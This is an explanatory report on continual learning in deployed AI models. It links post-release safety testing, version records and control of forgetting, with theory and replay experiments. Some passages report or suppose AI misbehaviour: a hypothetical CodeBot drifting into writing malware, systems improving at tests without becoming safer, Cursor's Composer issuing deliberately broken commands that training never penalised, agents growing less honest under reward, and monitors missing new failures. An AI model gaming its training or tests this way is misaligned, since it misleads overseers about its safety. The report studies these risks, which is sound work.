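# Continual learning in deployed AI: combining safety testing, auditability and control of forgetting

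## What it means for an AI system to keep learning after release

Continual learning means learning from a stream of new experience without retraining from scratch, while keeping earlier knowledge and skills. People learn this way all the time, but most AI models do not. A company trains a model, stops the training, tests the result and releases it, and the model then stays the same until the company replaces it. Persistent learning is continual learning that goes on after release and has effects that outlast a single session of use. A product with persistent learning could learn its users' habits and stop repeating old mistakes, but it would also gradually diverge from the version that was tested.

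### Weights, training and checkpoints

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which consists of a huge number of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights begin as random numbers, and training gradually adjusts them until the network turns inputs into useful outputs. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, equates learning with this change of weights, which does not happen when a user praises a model in a chat.

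*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, divides training into pre-training, fine-tuning and alignment. In pre-training, the model goes through an enormous body of text and predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word. This stage lowers the average of −log P(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}), a quantity that is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Fine-tuning continues training the model on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. Alignment then uses human judgements about which responses are better, partly to steer the model away from harmful output.

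A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment. Developers can test it, release it or train it further. For instance, the code-editor company Cursor built its coding models Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same openly available checkpoint, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Developers can also return to an earlier checkpoint, which is one form of rollback. The other form is removing a particular update.

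### The usual order, and what changes when learning continues

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez describes the usual order: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The later steps depend on freezing. When a government institute tests a model and writes a report, the findings apply to the model the public uses because it is the one the institute tested. They remain valid until the next version, when testing starts again.

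The large developers still work roughly this way. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) gives the order as "train, evaluate, and release". By late November 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released two more numbered models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, with a model card (a document on a model's capabilities and limits). Testing is already hard under these conditions. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for the evaluation group METR that some capabilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

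Barez gives the example of a coding assistant called CodeBot. Its developer trained it on code up to January, so its training data doesn't include libraries released in March, and it repeats a mistake on a team's code however often the team corrects it. Normally, the developer would eventually gather such feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and deploy it. If CodeBot kept learning after release, every accepted or rejected suggestion and every correction would adjust its weights during use. It would then learn to use the new libraries and stop repeating the mistake, but its weights in month six would differ from those in month one and from those of the checkpoint that passed the safety tests.

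A system that keeps learning after release will learn some bad lessons. A user asks CodeBot for code that exploits a security flaw, CodeBot refuses, and the user replies that she tests security for a living. Such claims are often true. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot will refuse less after thousands of these exchanges, even though nobody attacked it. The reported finding that CodeBot refuses to write malware will still be accurate for the checkpoint that was evaluated, but not for the current product. This change in behaviour relative to the evaluated checkpoint is called drift. Barez presents this as a scenario, not a measurement, and experiments are needed to determine how fast real systems drift and in which direction.

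A developer that updates one shared model every few hours can at least run a fixed set of tests after each update. But when a general-purpose system learns separately from each of a million users, there are a million systems to test, and they all change again the next day. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay also points out that if a system learns from everything it encounters, it learns from the tests too, and may get better at passing them without getting safer.

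### Three levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues give the most useful classification in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a preprint of May 2026. They describe a system by its internal state z, which can include past messages, stored notes and the weights. After turn t of session s, the system draws its answer to an input x from the probability distribution p(· | z_{s,t}, x). In a frozen system, z keeps its starting value, so the same question gets the same distribution of answers no matter who asks it or when. The levels in the classification differ in which part of z can change.

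Level 1 is in-context learning. The conversation accumulates in the context window, the text that a model can take into account at once, and earlier messages affect later answers. A new session starts empty. Level 2 is storage-based learning, in which the system writes information to an external store and consults it in later sessions, with its weights unchanged. A store that holds notes in readable language is a text memory. Level 3 is parameter-based learning, in which experience after release changes the system's own parameters, usually the weights. Only Levels 2 and 3 count as persistent.

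Suppose a team tells CodeBot to stop abbreviating variable names. With in-context learning, CodeBot complies until someone closes the chat. With a text memory, it saves the instruction to a file that it can use in later sessions and that people can read, edit or delete. With parameter-based learning, the habit also persists, but there is no text to read, edit or delete. Learning the habit slightly changes some of the weights, which also affects anything else that depended on them. Barez says nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

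In his essay, he therefore does not count memory or document retrieval as continual learning. The later preprint, which he co-wrote, includes both. The wider definition seems better for safety purposes, since a stored note can change what a system does just as a change to its weights can. But he separated the two because a bad note is far easier to find and remove than a bad change to the weights, and that remains true under the wider definition.

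Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count one-off fine-tuning by a user or a new version from the developer as continual learning, because neither is a continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. Existing products have already made this distinction less clear.

### What products do in December 2026

Every chatbot uses in-context learning, and storage-based learning has become an ordinary feature. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* mentions ChatGPT's memory of its users and the "auto memory" that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code uses to take notes on their preferences. Meta advertises an "Active Memory" that works across conversations. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2 December 2026) describes a variant in which Devotion's companion models learn how a firm works and refine each prompt before it reaches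 another company's large model. The article also says that the reasoning models firms use need repeated guidance, like new employees. Devotion sells a product meant to solve this problem, so the claim should be treated with some caution, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

Parameter-based learning is also on the market, in a restricted form. The clearest case is Cursor, which trains its autocomplete model, Tab, on which suggestions users accept and reject. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar loop for the company's larger coding model, using reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into reward signals, and uses these to adjust all the weights. It then runs the new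 version through its test suites and deploys it if there is no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026.

Composer seems best described as parameter-based learning that still has a freeze step, though one that lasts hours instead of months. Its updates come from live use and can arrive several times a day, and no user could tell which version wrote yesterday's code. Whether this counts as level 3 is debatable, because on a strict reading each checkpoint is simply a new version that the developer tests before release like any other. The testing is manageable because everyone shares one model and that model has one main job.

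Other companies take the same approach. In November 2026, the business outlet Inc. Russia reported on Trajectory, an 18-person startup whose customers connect an open model to their working applications and let the platform retrain it on feedback. The customers include Harvey, Rogo and Nvidia, and the founders stress that people keep control of the training. Some narrower systems also offer continual learning. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes an MVTec function that adapts industrial image recognition to changing production conditions.

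General-purpose models that rewrite their weights for each user, with no test in between, are still a research matter. In November 2026, a team from six American universities announced that an open model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them itself. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions, and three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains never added up and the result is not yet continual learning, though headlines can suggest otherwise. Nobody had independently replicated the result by late November.

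### Forgetting, and the pull between stability and plasticity

The oldest obstacle to updating a deployed model's weights is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after a small network that had learned one set of addition facts lost them while learning another. The problem persists in today's much larger networks, and Transformer cites some evidence that larger language models forget more. Forgetting happens because a network stores everything it has learned in shared weights, so changing them for a new task disturbs what it learned before. Refusals of harmful requests depend on those same weights and are not stored separately from other learning, such as knowledge of Python.

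Chen and colleagues express the goal of continual learning as minimising the sum of the expected errors on all tasks, 1 to T. But the learner meets the tasks one at a time. While it trains on task 5, the training process measures the error on that task but not on tasks 1 to 4, unless someone has made provision for it. Stability is a network's ability to keep old abilities, and plasticity is its remaining ability to acquire new ones. A frozen model has perfect stability and no plasticity, unrestricted updating gives up stability for plasticity, and every method in the field is a compromise between the two.

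Researchers usually sort continual learning methods into three families. Replay, which Chen and colleagues call rehearsal, mixes old examples, or stand-ins for them, into training on new data. Regularisation adds a penalty that limits how far weights or outputs move during new training. Architectural approaches put new learning into separate parts of the system and leave the old parts unchanged. The separate part is often an adapter, which is a small set of added weights, most commonly LoRA.

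### What a learning system would have to satisfy

Remembering is only part of what a deployed system needs. Three requirements matter here, and CodeBot can illustrate each.

- Safety testing means that, before an updated CodeBot reaches users, someone has checked that it still refuses to write malware and still helps with harmless requests that merely look similar.
- Auditability means that, after CodeBot puts a security hole into a customer's program, an inspector can establish which version did it, what that version had learned, when and from what.
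- Forgetting control means that CodeBot keeps its old skills and refusals while it learns a new library, and that its developer can make it lose a password that a user pasted in by mistake.

Deliberate removal of that last kind is called unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used the data in question. The requirements are treated together mainly because they interfere with one another. For example, removing the password produces a model that nobody has tested.

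### What different kinds of evidence can show

Pacchiardi and colleagues use the mathematics of chaos to argue that if tiny differences in a system's experience grow exponentially, no one can predict its behaviour beyond some horizon, even if they know the update rule perfectly. Their argument does not establish whether CodeBot is such a system. An experiment could show that it is, with a single pair of runs that start almost alike and diverge in this way. But even a thousand well-behaved runs could not rule the problem out, because some other sequence of inputs might still lead to bad behaviour. The same limit applies to most safety claims about learning systems, including claims that a method prevents forgetting because it did so on a benchmark.

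Laboratory work is good at isolating causes. To test whether a model had absorbed new facts, researchers at Georgia Tech invented elections, storms and football results dated 2030 to 2035, which no model could have seen before. Inc. Russia reports that their training method, Synapse, brought the Gemma 3 model to 79.07% accuracy on questions about these events, compared with 53.73% for an alternative. This is good evidence about the method but weak evidence about how it would handle real news, because the team has not tested Synapse as a complete system for updating a model with real news.

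Products have real users, which laboratories lack, and Jackson and colleagues remark that a programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer. Live training also reveals faults that few people would have thought to test for. For example, Composer began to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded such cases and so never penalised them. This evidence is limited because the company chooses what to publish and outsiders cannot rerun the experiment.

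Laws and regulatory guidance establish what a developer must do before and after changing a system, and sometimes what regulators believed was practical. They are not evidence of whether the required checks catch dangerous drift.

Informed people have disagreed widely about when continual learning will be solved. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that it would not happen within the next few years, while Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In November 2026 investors were still putting $45 million into Trajectory on the premise that models cannot learn from their mistakes without engineers. This seems to count against Douglas's prediction, though he could reasonably cite Composer in its defense. No one could test whether a solution was "satisfying", and a forecast about persistent learning is of little use for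 planning unless it specifies a test.

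## Theory on why the three requirements are linked

This section gives the argument for treating safety testing, auditability and forgetting control as one problem, although a developer could assign each to a separate team.

1. A safety test supports a claim about a deployed system only if that system is the one the testers examined, or is close enough to it in the respects that matter.
2. A system that learns in use moves away from the one they examined.
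3. Its safety behaviour depends on the same weights as everything else it has learned, so forgetting can be a safety failure.
4. Testing therefore has to continue after release, and each result holds for one version. Without a record of versions, nobody can tell which results still apply.
5. When a test reveals a bad update, someone has to undo it, which takes a record of the update and a way to remove it without damaging the rest.
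6. The removal produces another changed system, which needs a test.

Most of these steps appear in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay. The first step uses the words "close enough" because the deployed model doesn't need to be identical to the evaluated one. Barez suggests requiring the deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the evaluated one, and evaluating it again if it moves too far. He says nobody has fully developed this idea. One difficulty is choosing the distance, because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

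To support the third step, Pacchiardi and colleagues collect cases from one-off training in which changing one trait altered another. Rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often, and fine-tuning models on narrow kinds of misbehaviour has made them misbehave in much broader settings. These cases are only analogies for continual learning, but they involve the same kind of change to shared weights.

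A system can also become unsafe without forgetting anything. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post about language-model agents, treats deployment as an extra phase of training whose objective is to do well at the system's job. Developers can choose their own training environments with alignment in mind, but by default nobody chooses customers' tasks that way. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and a system rewarded in a similar way might too. The post also discusses value systematisation, in which an agent starts treating its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For instance, an agent that reflects on its goals might notice that being helpful, harmless and honest sometimes conflict, and put one above the others. That conclusion could spread between agents that share a memory or weight updates.

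The point about incentives is the most convincing because it assumes only ordinary training. The point about reflection is more speculative, and researchers disagree about whether agents will question their own goals. Preventing all forgetting would not keep a system safe if it were rewarded for the wrong behavior, so testers have to check for new dispositions as well as lost ones.

Records matter more once a system learns, because it no longer has obvious versions. Barez notes that everyone knows which model "GPT-4-0613" refers to. A model that has changed slightly after each of ten million interactions has no natural point where one version ends and the next begins. The developer has to create these points by saving checkpoints and logging what happened between them.

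### Removing one requirement at a time

Suppose that CodeBot's developer keeps perfect records and can remove anything CodeBot has learned, but runs no tests after release. The log records that in May CodeBot learned from 3,000 conversations in which users pushed back against refusals, but nothing in it shows that CodeBot now writes malware for one in five users who ask for it. The developer could reverse the change in an afternoon but has no reason to until somebody gets hurt. Control of forgetting also requires a list of what CodeBot must keep, and developers usually make such a list precise by writing tests.

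If the developer restores the tests but keeps no records, they might see CodeBot pass the malware test on Monday and fail it on Thursday. They couldn't tell which of the week's updates caused the failure, or which customers received code from the faulty version. They also couldn't go back to Monday's model, because a saved and labelled checkpoint is itself a record.

If the developer has tests and records but can only control forgetting by restoring whole checkpoints, it knows that CodeBot has gone wrong and which update caused the fault. It can still return to a checkpoint from before that update. This is the mildest of the three failures, since going back to a tested checkpoint works today and requires no new test. But CodeBot loses everything it has learned since. If the fault surfaces after 40 days, 40 days of good lessons disappear with the bad one, and a developer that often has to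 do this ends up with something close to a frozen model. Daily requests to delete personal data would make the method unworkable.

The links are therefore not equally strong. Nobody can manage a learning system's safety without tests and records, whereas a lack of fine-grained control over forgetting mainly makes the system worse at learning, at least until deletion is required.

### Where the requirements conflict

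The requirements conflict most clearly over stored data. Replay protects old skills by keeping old examples, and an audit log is most useful if it contains what the system learned from, but deletion requires removing some of that material. Suppose a user pastes a password into CodeBot and later asks the developer to remove it. Unlearning the password from the weights achieves little if the replay store still holds the conversation, because CodeBot will learn it again in the next round of training. An audit log that stores the conversation also keeps the password. The developer could log a fingerprint of each conversation instead of its text, which would be enough to prove later that CodeBot had trained on a given conversation, but would not help an inspector understand why that conversation did harm.

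Methods that protect existing knowledge also don't distinguish good lessons from bad ones. If CodeBot learns on Monday that anyone who claims to test security for a living should get exploit code, such a method will protect that lesson on Tuesday. A more effective method will make the lesson harder to remove. Developers could protect only what has passed a test, but how well this works would be limited by the quality of the tests.

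Fast learning also conflicts with record-keeping. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that reinforcement-learning systems should keep learning after release wherever the world is too complex to master in advance and a trustworthy reward signal remains available. They advise practitioners to treat checkpoints "as evolving rather than versioned artifacts". This helps fresh feedback reach the model quickly, but it makes it much harder for an inspector to establish which version wrote a piece of code. The paper also recommends continuously monitoring drift and safety constraints, with fallback policies in case the learner misbehaves. A fallback policy is a checkpoint that somebody has saved, labelled and decided to trust, so practitioners who keep one can't fully follow the advice against versioning.

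### Whether simpler arrangements would be enough

The most practical objection is that developers could release updates often and test each one. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can be a form of continual learning, but object that performance decays between rounds and that people, rather than the system, usually decide when to retrain. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while a continual learner keeps working. They conclude that fixed policies are not a safer alternative. The example shows that never updating a policy has risks, but it does not cover a developer who retrains and tests the pendulum's controller every week.

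For one shared model with one main job, frequent tested releases do seem to be enough, as Cursor's five-hour cycle suggests. The requirements are still linked, because each release needs a test, a label and a way to reverse it. Frequent tested releases become much harder when every user has a separate model. Pacchiardi and colleagues call testing after every step infeasible in that case, which may be slightly too strong for automatic tests. If a million copies each change once a day and a test suite takes ten minutes on one machine, about 7,000 machines could run all the tests. A large company could afford that, but evaluators look for the most serious dangers by having experts try to make a model misbehave, and the company could not afford a team of experts for every copy.

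Another objection is that text memory avoids the whole problem, since people can read and delete the notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours this design largely for these reasons, and adds that a filter can check what the system actually retained instead of everything it saw. Text memory therefore greatly helps with auditability and deletion, but it helps less with safety testing. After months of use, a memory contains chains of notes that depend on one another, and evaluators can't easily invent a realistic equivalent before release. Stored notes also affect which notes the system retrieves next, so a bad habit can reinforce itself without any single note looking dangerous. Text files are also easier to copy than weights, so a harmful set of notes can spread more easily. Text memory still seems the safer choice where it works well enough, but experiments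 are needed to find out where it does.

A third view, that each of the three requirements can have its own solution, is partly right. Better tests would help even if unlearning made no progress, but a solution to one requirement can make another harder, as a replay store does for deletion. Similar problems arise for safeguards outside the model. Developers calibrate monitors on the released checkpoint, and after enough learning a monitor may raise alarms about things the system now handles well, or miss failures that did not exist at release. Separate teams could work on the three requirements, but they would have to agree in advance on what each may store and change.

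### What the impossibility results assume

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, worked out what a learner would need in order never to forget. Let θ stand for a model's weights, and suppose there is a yes-or-no criterion for doing well enough on a task, such as an error below some limit. SAT_t is the set of all θ that pass on task t. A learner that never forgets must hold, after every task, a θ that lies in

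SAT_1 ∩ SAT_2 ∩ … ∩ SAT_t,

the overlap of all the sets so far. Finding a point in the overlap is at least as hard as finding out whether any overlap exists. For sufficiently awkward sets, that question makes the learner's task NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The theorem assumes almost nothing about how tasks resemble one another. It requires the possible sets to include every polytope (a shape with flat sides) or every member of a more intricate family of shapes called tropical hypersurfaces. The paper's illustration, a linear model whose error must stay small on every example, is less convincing than the general idea. A learner that kept the full list of past constraints would only have to solve a linear program, which computers do quickly, so the difficulty must come from the form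 in which the learner stores the past rather than from linear models as such. The result also concerns the worst case, and the paper notes that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate methods with guarantees.

The second theorem shows that, under fairly mild conditions, a learner that never forgets must have perfect memory. This means it can reconstruct at least one setting of the weights from every equivalence class that past tasks have not ruled out, where two settings are equivalent if they pass and fail exactly the same tasks. A learner that has lost track of one of these classes may fail the next task, because it doesn't know what that task will be and only settings in the lost class may pass it. Perfect memory does not require storing every old example exactly. But Knoblauch and colleagues think the need for it explains why replay, which stores an approximation of the past, has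 tended to do better than regularisation, which relies on an assumption about where the overlap lies.

The same notation shows why deletion needs more than perfect memory. Suppose there are five possible settings, a to e. Task 1 allows a, b and c, task 2 allows b, c and d, and task 3 allows c, d and e. Only c passes all three, so a learner that stores this result has forgotten nothing. If it must then behave as if task 3 had never happened, it should allow both b and c. But it can't work this out from the stored result and the details of task 3, because it has no record of whether b also failed task 1 or task 2. This links control of forgetting to auditability, because a learner can retain past learning by storing only the combined effect, but it needs a separate record of each task to undo part of that learning.

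How much memory is necessary? Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, give an answer in bits. Their learner meets k tasks in sequence and may draw as many examples from each as it likes. At the end it must have an error of at most ε on every task. The quantity d is the VC dimension, which measures how rich the set of possible rules is, and b is the number of bits in one example. They prove that for some sets of rules, any learner that sees the tasks only once needs memory of at least the order of

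k · d · b / ε.

Doubling the number of tasks doubles the memory a learner needs, even though a single rule is right on all of them. The proof represents the learner's memory as messages passed between people. Alice sees the early tasks and writes to Bob, who sees the last task and writes to Charlie, who has to label a test example. Alice doesn't know which early task will matter, so a short message from her probably leaves out what Charlie needs, and Bob can compensate only with a very long message.

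Repeated passes greatly reduce the memory needed. With c passes over the tasks, memory proportional to (k/ε)^(2/c) · d · b is enough, apart from some slower-growing factors. For 1,000 tasks and an error of 1%, k/ε is 100,000, and ten passes reduce that factor to 10. This is why Chen and colleagues regard replay as the most promising approach. However, the theorem assumes that the learner can return to each task for new examples, and it doesn't count the storage of those examples as memory. CodeBot gets Python questions every day without anyone storing them, but it can revisit an old conversation only if somebody has kept it. Safety training is one of the easier cases, because the developer owns the examples and can revisit them without keeping any user's data.

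These bounds apply to hard cases, so neither shows that a particular language model must lose a particular refusal. The same paper notes that deep networks have previously solved problems that learning theory predicted were intractable. The memory bound deserves somewhat more weight than the hardness result because it concerns how much information must be stored, which better computation cannot reduce.

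A learner could also stop trying to remember everything. In Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the goal is the highest average reward over an unlimited future, given a fixed amount of computation per step:

maximise lim inf (as T → ∞) of E[(R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T) / T].

A developer with unlimited computation and memory could avoid catastrophic forgetting by retraining the model from scratch after every new example. When computation is limited, forgetting can improve average performance. The monograph's example is a small network that predicts electricity prices in a world with two alternating seasons. The network can't store both patterns, so it does best by relearning each one when its season arrives. Losing information that will never be useful again isn't catastrophic, and losing a skill matters little if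 the system can quickly relearn it, as a programmer can relearn an old language.

This account is sensible for most skills but poor for safety. If a CodeBot forgets how to refuse malware requests and relearns it only after the first incident, the harm has already been done. Kumar and colleagues also point out that an agent that acts very badly for its first 10,000 steps can have the same long-run average reward as one that never does, and Behdin and colleagues warn that average reward is a doubtful measure wherever failures are irreversible. If malware requests are rare and the penalty for answering them is modest, a learner with limited capacity may earn a higher average reward by forgetting to refuse them. Developers therefore need to list the behaviours that must be retained regardless of their effect on average reward, and to test for them separately.

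### Trajectories and what runs can prove

The results so far concern what a learner can retain, whereas Pacchiardi and colleagues ask whether anyone can predict what it will become. In their formalism, the internal state z changes after each turn according to the input x, the output y and the feedback r. The state of a large model contains billions of numbers, most of which an evaluator cannot interpret, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it in a behavioural profile b. The profile covers what the system can do (capabilities) and what it tends to do (propensities), much as psychologists describe people by their traits rather than their full history. The path of the state or the profile over time is called a trajectory. Two copies of CodeBot that start in the same state follow different trajectories as they serve different users, and each copy's answers affect what its users ask next.

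The profile leaves out individual facts, such as a memorised password, and the tools and permissions a system has. Leaving out a password is reasonable because it is not a trait, but a system's profile could therefore show no problems even if the system retained something it was supposed to delete. Deletion has to be checked separately from behaviour.

Evaluators would like to map the profiles that a system can reach and forecast where a given copy is heading. One obstacle is sensitivity to small differences. If a gap δ between two states grows roughly as δ · e^(λt), with λ above zero, then measuring the starting state more precisely extends the forecast very little. For example, if the gap doubles every ten sessions, a thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about a hundred sessions. Randomness in the outputs doesn't remove the problem, because random systems can amplify small differences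 too.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, regions of its state space that nearby trajectories move towards and then stay in. CodeBot might usually settle into cautious helpfulness. But if it begins to comply with dubious requests, it may attract users who make and reward more of them, and settle into much worse behaviour. Runs that lead to one attractor give no information about the others. A system can have either obstacle without the other, and an attacker can look for both.

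Two runs that diverge prove sensitivity, provided both use the same random choices, and one run that ends in a second attractor proves that the attractor exists. Ruling out both obstacles is harder because it requires covering every possible state and every sequence of inputs, and the boundaries between regions may be so intricate that a dangerous path lies right beside a safe one. More runs can make it less likely that a common problem has gone unnoticed, which is valuable when the danger comes from ordinary use, but they help much less against someone who deliberately searches for a rare failure.

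A proof about the update rule can rule out both obstacles, which runs can't do. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest contractive rules, under which two copies that receive the same inputs always become more alike. If each step multiplies the distance between the copies by at most q, where q is below 1, neither obstacle can arise for a given stream of inputs. But the effect of an early lesson on the state shrinks in the same way. With q = 0.99, less than 0.005% of that effect remains after 1,000 steps. A fully contractive system is easy to predict partly because it forgets, so contraction is more attractive for some parts of a system than for all of it.

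### A proof that survives learning

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, April 2026) instead proves that one safety property holds throughout later training. It studies a small reinforcement-learning agent that has learned one task safely and now has to adapt to another. The developer supplies a function that labels an action unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. The method then finds a box around the agent's current weights, θ − α ≤ θ′ ≤ θ + α, such that every setting inside the box chooses a safe action wherever an unsafe one is possible. It finds the box by bounding the network's outputs for all these settings at once. After each step of later training, the method moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

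The certificate relies on a probability threshold. Let M be the largest number of safe actions in any state that also has an unsafe one. If the total probability of the safe actions is above M/(M + 1) in every such state, at least one safe action must be more likely than every unsafe action, so an agent that always takes its most likely action will act safely. When M is 1, the threshold is one half.

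Tests of SafeAdapt used small grid worlds, with ten runs for each. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a 4×4 grid without falling into holes, which then move. After unrestricted training on the new layout, 10% of trips across the old one were safe. Elastic weight consolidation, a common form of regularisation that penalises changes to important weights, raised this to 60%, and SafeAdapt kept it at 100%. The agent mastered the new layout with all three methods. On an 8×8 grid, SafeAdapt did somewhat worse than the others on the new task, so the guarantee may reduce plasticity more as the problem grows.

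The guarantee covers safety on the original task but not on the new one, and it doesn't ensure that the box contains a good solution to either. It also requires a finite list of states and actions, a safe action in every dangerous state, an original agent that meets the threshold, and an agent that always picks its top-ranked action. CodeBot meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody can list every request it might receive, no simple function labels a piece of code as malware, and language models usually sample their words instead of always taking the most likely one. The bounds also become looser in deeper networks, which could make the box too small for the agent to learn much.

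Still, SafeAdapt shows that "close enough" belongs in the first step of the argument. The deployed agent can differ from the one the developer checked, because the check covers every agent whose weights lie in the box. An inspector who has the weights and the box can confirm that the certificate still applies by comparing the weights with the box's bounds, without running another test. No one has yet found such a box large enough for a language model to learn in.

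## Experiments on replaying old examples

The theoretical results above suggest that replay should work well against forgetting. Experiments can show how much old data is enough in practice and what resources replay requires.

### How a replay step works

The developer keeps a store of earlier examples, M. Each update of the weights uses a batch of examples, and replay fills part of the batch from M at random. With a batch of 1,000 and a replay share of 25%, the model trains on 750 new examples and 250 old ones. Plain experience replay minimises

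L_new(θ) + β · E_{(x,y)∼M} [ℓ(y, f_θ(x))].

L_new is the average error on the new data, and ℓ(y, f_θ(x)) is the error of the model's prediction f_θ(x) when the right answer is y. E averages this error over the store, and β sets the weight given to old examples. A 25% share of old examples corresponds to β = 1/3.

If the store can't hold every example, the developer needs a rule for what to keep. A common choice is reservoir sampling. Once a store of size m is full, the nth example in the stream enters it with probability m/n and replaces a randomly chosen example already there. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the store, and the developer doesn't need to know how long the stream will last or where one task ends and the next begins.

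### Storing the old model's scores

A network that sorts images gives each class a raw score before it turns the scores into probabilities. The scores contain more information than the right answer does. For instance, they might show that the network took a picture for a cat but thought a dog far more likely than a lorry. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, proposed saving these scores. Their method, Dark Experience Replay (DER), stores each example x with the scores z that the network gave it at the time, and penalises later departures from them:

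L_new(θ) + α · E_{(x,z)∼M} [‖z − h_θ(x)‖²],

where h_θ(x) stands for the current scores and α sets the strength of the penalty. Scores saved just after an abrupt change in the data can be badly wrong, so a variant called DER++ also trains on the right answers.

One of their tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, which the network learned two classes at a time. With no protection against forgetting, it ended at 19.6% accuracy, and a version of elastic weight consolidation, a regularisation method, did no better. With a store of 200 images, plain replay reached 44.8%, DER 61.9% and DER++ 64.9%, while training on all ten classes together gave 92.2%. With 5,120 stored images, plain replay reached 82.5% and DER++ 85.2%, so the larger store removed most of DER++'s advantage over plain replay.

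DER is attractive for a system like CodeBot because the saved scores could come from the checkpoint that passed the safety tests. But it preserves that checkpoint's mistakes, and the scores take up far more space for language models than for image classifiers. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens produces 150,000 scores per token of text, which take up about 300 kilobytes at two bytes each. Saving them for 5 billion tokens would take 1.5 petabytes. The developer could instead keep the old checkpoint and recompute the scores when needed, but that would take more computation.

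### Using old examples to check each update

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) and its faster version, A-GEM, use stored examples to check each update. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how the error would change with each weight. Let g be the gradient on the new batch and g_M the gradient on stored examples. If the dot product g · g_M is negative, a small step that reduces the new error will increase the old one. GEM computes a gradient for every earlier task and looks for the update closest to g that conflicts with none of them, so it becomes slower as tasks accumulate. A-GEM computes one average gradient over the stored examples and, if g conflicts with it, replaces g with g − [(g · g_M) / (g_M · g_M)] g_M. In the CIFAR-10 test with 200 stored images, GEM reached only 25.5% and A-GEM 20.0%, and storing 5,120 images barely helped either method. This may be because both methods try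 to keep the error on stored examples from rising but don't train on those examples directly.

### How much replay language models need

Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, towards the end of pre-training. The rate has to go up again for the model to learn a large new dataset. Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, studied this in models with 405 million weights, focusing on new datasets of over 200 billion tokens. Raising the rate and lowering it again helped the models learn the new data but also made them forget more. The team tested replay as a way to reduce this forgetting. Later work has looked more closely at how much replay is worthwhile.

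In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of French, then German. They measured the loss on each language, which is lower when the model predicts text better. For a model with 560 million weights, the average loss across the three languages at the end of training was 2.90 without replay, 2.40 with 25% replay and 2.29 with 50%. For a model with 6 billion weights, the corresponding losses were 1.47, 1.08 and 0.97.

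Most of the gain therefore came from raising the replay share to 25%, which adds a third to the computation per new token. A 50% share doubles it. The team concluded that 25% replay is a better use of computation than a larger model, but that going from 25% to 50% is a worse use than a larger model. For example, the model with 560 million weights and 25% replay did better than a model with 1.1 billion weights and no replay (2.40 against 2.50), and needed about two-thirds of the computation.

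These averages overstate how much forgetting replay prevented, at least in the largest model. After the English stage, before any French, the 6-billion-parameter model had an English loss of 1.90 without replay and 1.20 with a 25% replay share. Both losses had risen by 0.10 by the end of training, so the model with replay was better at English mainly because it had learned English better during the English stage. The 1.1-billion-parameter model gives clearer evidence that replay reduced forgetting, since its English loss rose by 0.70 without replay and by 0.28 with it.

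Abbes and colleagues also tried a procedure called Reptile, which, like GEM, is meant to make gradients agree. Every 500 batches, it moves the weights nine-tenths of the way back to their values 500 batches earlier. Adding Reptile to 25% replay lowered the 6-billion-parameter model's final average from 1.08 to 0.91 with almost no extra compute.

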